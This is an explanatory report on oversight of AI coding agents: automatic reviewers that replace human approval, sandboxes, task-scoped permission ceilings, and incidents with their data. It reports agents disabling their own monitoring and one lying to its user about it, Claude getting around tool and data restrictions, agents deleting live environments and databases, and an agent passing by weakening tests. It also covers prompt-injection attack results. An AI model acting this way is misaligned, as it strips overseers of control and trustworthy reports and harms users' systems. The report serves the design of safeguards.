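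Experienced developers also approve actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits and cannot show what caused the difference, but it gives little reason to think that warning people about the risks would make them review actions more closely.

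### What the reviewer misses

The 89% figure is for clearly dangerous commands. Before the March launch, Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people had caught the kind of action the reviewer sometimes missed.

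In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Improvements after the first round cut the share of attacks missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live system. But users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

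### What experienced users do instead

People were already giving Claude Code more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Newer users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Counting the work Claude does between an instruction and its next stop as one turn, they interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

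Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since people who approve an action beforehand have less need to interrupt it. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the agent may have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

Interrupting also differs from approving in that it can redirect work that is going wrong but comes too late once a command has deleted a database. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction. Similarly, 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

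Coding agents are harder to watch when they work for longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat.

The February study also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Anthropic described these stops in the study as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now weakens this check by encouraging Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. The tester study did not measure the value of these questions.

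Anthropic used the February findings to advise governments against requiring a person to approve every action. The later evidence mostly supports this advice, because a legal duty to click "approve" would not make anyone read the command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the advice, since such a law would slow down its product.

### OpenAI's Codex keeps a boundary under the reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gave much the same reasons as Anthropic. Frustrated users were turning off all restrictions, writing rules that allowed any Python command, or approving commands they did not understand.

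According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex instead runs by default inside a *sandbox*, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. The agent can usually change files only in the current workspace, and network access is off. It needs approval only to go outside those limits. With Auto-review, another agent gives that approval, but the sandbox does not change.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route in four of the refused cases and stops to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

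The sandbox helps most when a command's text doesn't show what it will do. If "python3 setup.py" runs hidden code that tries to upload files, the sandbox stops the upload without anyone having to predict it. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode, but Anthropic's engineers described sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Without a sandbox, safety depends much more on the reviewer's reading of the command. Codex's reviewer can also wrongly approve an action, which then runs outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it.

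In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from differences between the models. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Hall notes on the technology site 9to5Mac that OpenAI at one point kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of automatic approval as a precaution. Tying the amount of human review to a model's power is sensible, but Anthropic's default did not do this.

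### A better check, or less human control

One reading of this history is that human approval had already failed and Anthropic replaced it with something stronger. The tester study strongly supports this reading for obvious dangers. For users with very broad allow rules, auto mode even tightened control, because commands that had run unseen now went to a reviewer. Keeping the prompts would have preserved little more than the appearance of human control.

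On the other reading, each improvement moved authority further from people, and the standard of comparison also changed. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode for isolated environments and compared it with skipping every check. Its engineers wrote that for someone who approved each action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression". By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and it made auto mode the default on ordinary machines. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

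The new default also applied only to users who had never changed their starting mode. It moved them from manual approval to auto mode, which might be worse for the careful users among them. Users who had chosen another mode, including those who skipped all checks, kept it. Anthropic might ask them once to switch.

The October extension has even weaker support. Anthropic says its August data is specific to Claude Code, and according to the February study, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Developers can also often undo a change to a file by restoring an old version, while an email can't be taken back once someone has read it.

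Both readings are partly right. The first is more convincing about the old prompts, which stopped too little to be worth keeping in that form. But their failure does not show that people should decide less, because Anthropic chose how many prompts to show and how to word them, and people judge plans and plain-language requests much more actively. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Claude Code users can write rules that require approval for particular commands. Making a few such prompts the default would keep people involved in the decisions they are most likely to examine.

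| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: human approval of commands | Anthropic for the default, users for their own sessions | The command did not run | Barely, because the company holds the usage data | Constant interruptions | Emptied for many users, then openly lifted as the default |
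| Claude Code: automatic reviewer | Anthropic, administrators and users | The action does not run without a verdict | Partly, through published tests | Some harmless actions blocked | Refused-and-held in many cases, with known misses |
| Claude Code: check on deleting critical folders when other checks are off | Anthropic, then users through a switch | The software refused the deletion | Yes, in the documentation | Interrupted unattended work | Openly lifted, as an option |
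| Codex: human approval at the sandbox boundary | OpenAI and users | The action waited | Barely, because the company holds the usage data | Frequent interruptions | Openly lifted, as an option |

Neither of Anthropic's posts on the reviewer's performance gives a miss rate at which the company would bring back manual approval. The French surveillance trial had the same gap. Anthropic could set such a rate, test every new version on a fixed set of real cases of overreach and publish the results. If it compared each version only with distracted human approvers, almost any reviewer could pass.

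## Agents that carry permissions too far, and permissions that expire

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code judges an agent's commands one at a time. The damage a wrong judgment can do depends on what the agent can access. Many agents have all of their user's access, including access the user received for some other job.

### 44 incidents of overextended authority

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew their 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public databases of AI failures. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, entries tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked the linked news reports and discarded 255 cases that did not involve a real agent, an actual failure or a breakdown between an agent and people. They also checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found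 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 cases.

The category for delegated authority that outgrows its purpose contains 44 incidents. In 16 of these, a person was involved at each step, and the problem was usually access to data. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private, because withdrawing the permission had no effect on stored copies. In the other 28, the agent worked with more autonomy and used its user's authority for new activities.

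High-autonomy cases are 64% of this category but only 35% of the whole set. These counts can't show whether autonomy makes the failure more likely, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. If people had given agents 10 million high-autonomy tasks and 1 million low-autonomy ones, the rates would be 2.8 and 16 incidents per million, so the failure would be more common in low-autonomy tasks. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so they involve different products and press coverage. Failures that companies catch internally rarely reach the databases.

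### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was using the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro, which had the engineer's elevated access, deleted the environment it was working on to rebuild it. This took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Changes to live systems normally needed sign-off from two people. Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in that process along with the access, so the engineer's standing satisfied the rule even though the engineer was no longer making the decision. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times report that revealed the outage, gives a slightly different account, in which AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and the engineer did not need a second approval. In both accounts, no second person considered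 the deletion.

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have happened with any tool or with none. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. No customer asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, employees disagreed, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

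The agent made a difference, even though Amazon is right that the access was at fault and that the harm was small. Excess access can be harmless for years if the person who holds it never uses it, and most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a bug. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but even if the engineer had approved the deletion, only one person would have made the decision, and the rule was meant to require two.

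AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. If another agent can act as the peer, the new rule could fail much as the old one did.

Another case in the set involved a credential instead of a role. A Cursor coding agent doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS used a token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and it deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds.

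### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents doing routine programming work had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

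These agents interpreted an instruction too broadly, whereas Kiro used access it already had. But both kinds of failure required excessive access, because an agent that cannot change its own monitoring cannot weaken it, however it interprets an instruction. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, or got around a limit in one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact. Like the Operator agent's egg purchase, these were breaches rather than authority creep.

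Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This limit means Anthropic will learn less from the tests about how Claude behaves on the live web, where many customers use it.

### How the proposed limits work

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an agent's access close to what its task needs.

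Permissions that end with the task replace credentials that an agent receives in advance and keeps afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a version in which the agent starts with an identity that proves which program it is but gives it no power to act. When the agent proposes an action, the system checks who delegated the task, whether the action fits the task, and whether the details and timing are acceptable. If these checks pass, the system issues a permission for that action only.

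Security engineers have wanted to limit access task by task since at least 1975, but companies granted access by job role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every piece of work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions as it assigns the work. Kiro would then have received the access needed to fix the bug instead of the engineer's access. Deciding what a task needs is hard, since "fix this bug" might or might not include rebuilding an environment. There is also no widely used vocabulary for recording an approved purpose in a form other systems can enforce.

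*Subset permissions* apply when an agent hands part of its work to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let the first agent pass on only the access that the subtask requires. An agent preparing a sales report might let a helper read certain rows of a customer database but not change them. If an attacker takes over the helper, the damage is limited to those rows. The rule also needs a shared limit on total actions. Otherwise, an agent with 20 actions left could create five helpers and give each of them 20, allowing 100 actions in total even though no helper has more than the first agent had.

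Authority that depends on evidence can fall as well as rise. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under normal market conditions. If the market becomes chaotic, those tests no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The authorization system then lowers the agent's trading limit or requires human approval, and can restore the agent's authority later.

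That design also numbers each version of the agent's authority. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41, and the order is still queued when the limit falls and version 42 begins. The gateway then rejects the order because its approval is out of date. Without that check, an approval could stay in effect after the authority behind it ended, as the surveillance court's certification did when Section 702 expired.

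Tomašev and colleagues propose basing an agent's authority partly on its reputation. New or poorly rated agents would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good record would work with little intervention. They warn that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks.

*A permission ceiling*, such as the one Zhang designed, sits above all such evidence.

### An agent with a starting grant, a ceiling and an expiry time

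Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a software project. The agent may start by reading the project and running its tests. The ceiling on its permissions also allows it to edit files and upload changes to one branch, a copy kept apart from the main version, but not to publish to the live service. Its permissions expire after two hours or five uploads, whichever comes first.

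| Time | What happens | Permissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The grant begins | Read, test |
| 9:10 | The agent reproduces the failure and asks to edit files | Read, test, edit |
| 9:40 | All tests pass, and the agent asks to upload to the branch and publish to the live service | Read, test, edit, upload to the branch |
| 9:50 | The agent creates a sub-agent to write a summary | Unchanged, and the sub-agent may only read |
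| 11:00 | The grant expires | None |

At 9:40 the monitor, a program outside the agent's control, accepts the evidence but grants only the requested permissions that fall within the ceiling. Only the developer can replace the ceiling, by issuing a new grant.

Zhang measures expiry in actions instead of time. The PocketOS case supports this approach, because an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds can do a great deal in two hours.

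The grant also lists the kinds of change that can happen without suspending it. If the agent added a tool with network access at 9:30 and the list did not allow for that, the monitor would suspend the whole grant, even if the agent's next action was below the ceiling. This in effect builds a re-approval trigger into the permission. Moving from testing to publishing can also trigger re-approval, even though the software is the same, because the consequences of a mistake have changed.

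### Why the ceiling limits the harm

The agent earned its last extension by passing the tests, but it had been able to edit files since 9:10, and those files may have included the tests. It could have passed by weakening a test instead of fixing the bug, either because it misunderstood the task or because an attacker had planted instructions in something it read. In that case, it would have earned the extension through behaviour that the evidence requirement was meant to screen out.

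Suppose a bad upload costs $1,000 to clean up and a bad release to the live service costs $1 million. With the ceiling and the allowance of five uploads, bad uploads can cost at most $5,000, regardless of test results. If there is instead no fixed ceiling, and ten successful test runs earn the agent the right to publish, the possible loss is at least $1 million from the first day, because the agent can produce those ten results itself. Zhang proves more generally that if an agent can generate all the evidence for every promotion, the only guaranteed limit on losses is the one at the highest level it could reach.

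Here the ceiling limits what one upload can do, and the allowance limits how many uploads there can be. The allowance matters as much as the ceiling. The reviewer who approved ten small extensions to the refund program had a limit on each extension but none on how many could be approved.

Evidence is still useful below the ceiling because it makes ordinary mistakes rarer and keeps powers away from an agent that handles them badly. It can even serve as a security limit if part of it must come from outside the agent's reach, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh signature. The agent must not be able to inherit that signature, as Kiro in effect did, and the person must read what they sign, which few users of Claude Code's permission prompts did.

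Agents also tend to accumulate permissions, since they have no reason to give up the ones they have earned. Zhang suggests removing any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the agent's usual exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way.

The ceiling also has gaps. Permission to read private files and permission to send data over a network may each be acceptable, but together they let an agent leak the files. Zhang's proof covers which effects an agent can have, but not what information passes between them. It also assumes that every action goes through the monitor and that nothing tampers with it. The October disclosures show how both assumptions can fail. Claude found a way around a limit in its own tool, and OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring. Zhang would therefore not let an agent change the monitor,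 the approval rules or the logs under its ordinary authority.

### What has been tested

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Permissions computed for each task | An evaluation found the approach feasible but identified obstacles to deployment |
| Subset permissions and reputation, as Tomašev and colleagues propose | A proposal on paper |
| Authority that follows evidence | Scenario tests with a simulated trading broker |
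| Fixed ceiling with evidence below it | Mathematical proofs |
| Separate ratings for capability and permission | Use on one working data agent at ExxonMobil |

The tests with the simulated broker checked whether the software reduced authority, restored it and rejected outdated orders as designed. They do not show that the design would prevent harm in a real market or work in a hospital. Zhang lists what a first experiment on ceilings should measure, including how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to authorise the agent again.

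In *Separating Capability from Permission*, ExxonMobil researchers Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. At the third level of permission, an agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints but no longer approve steps. The company deliberately kept a data-engineering agent at a lower level of permission than its capability would have allowed, because of the risk, the difficulty of reversing mistakes and the organisation's readiness. So a business can withhold authority from a capable system, but it sets the level itself and can raise it.

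| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: two-person sign-off before the outage | Amazon | The rule stayed, and so did the engineer's excess access | No, until employees spoke to the press | Slower repairs | Emptied |
| Amazon: peer review added afterwards | Amazon | It stays | Barely | Slower repairs | Never tested, on the public record |
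| OpenAI: monitoring of internal agents | OpenAI, and in two cases the agents | It stayed on | Only through OpenAI's reports | Extra engineering work | Emptied in those two cases |
| Anthropic: no live web access in internal evaluations | Anthropic | The block stays | Only through Anthropic's reports | Less realistic tests | Never tested, on the public record |
| ExxonMobil: allowed level for its data agent | ExxonMobil | It stays | No | More staff time | Never tested, on the public record |

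### When tight permissions lead to broad ones

People who find a permission system too restrictive often switch it off, as many Claude Code users did. A ceiling that interrupts work every few minutes could lead users to do the same, leaving them less protected than a looser ceiling would have. Zhang acknowledges that a high ceiling protects little, a low one gets in the way, and repeated requests for consent wear people out.

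This objection is serious for narrow permissions that a person has to grant by hand, but weaker for permissions that software issues automatically for each task, because the user sees a prompt only when the agent needs something unusual. Tomašev and colleagues would also let agents keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, and save temporary permissions and human approval for high-stakes work. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and only five of them delete live data or publish something, a limit that excludes only those five interrupts the user five times.

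Someone still has to choose the ceiling. Users in a hurry will tend to set it high, and an administrator who sets it for them will keep getting requests to raise it, each with a good reason. An organisation could at least record every increase and compare the current ceiling with the first one it issued rather than last month's.
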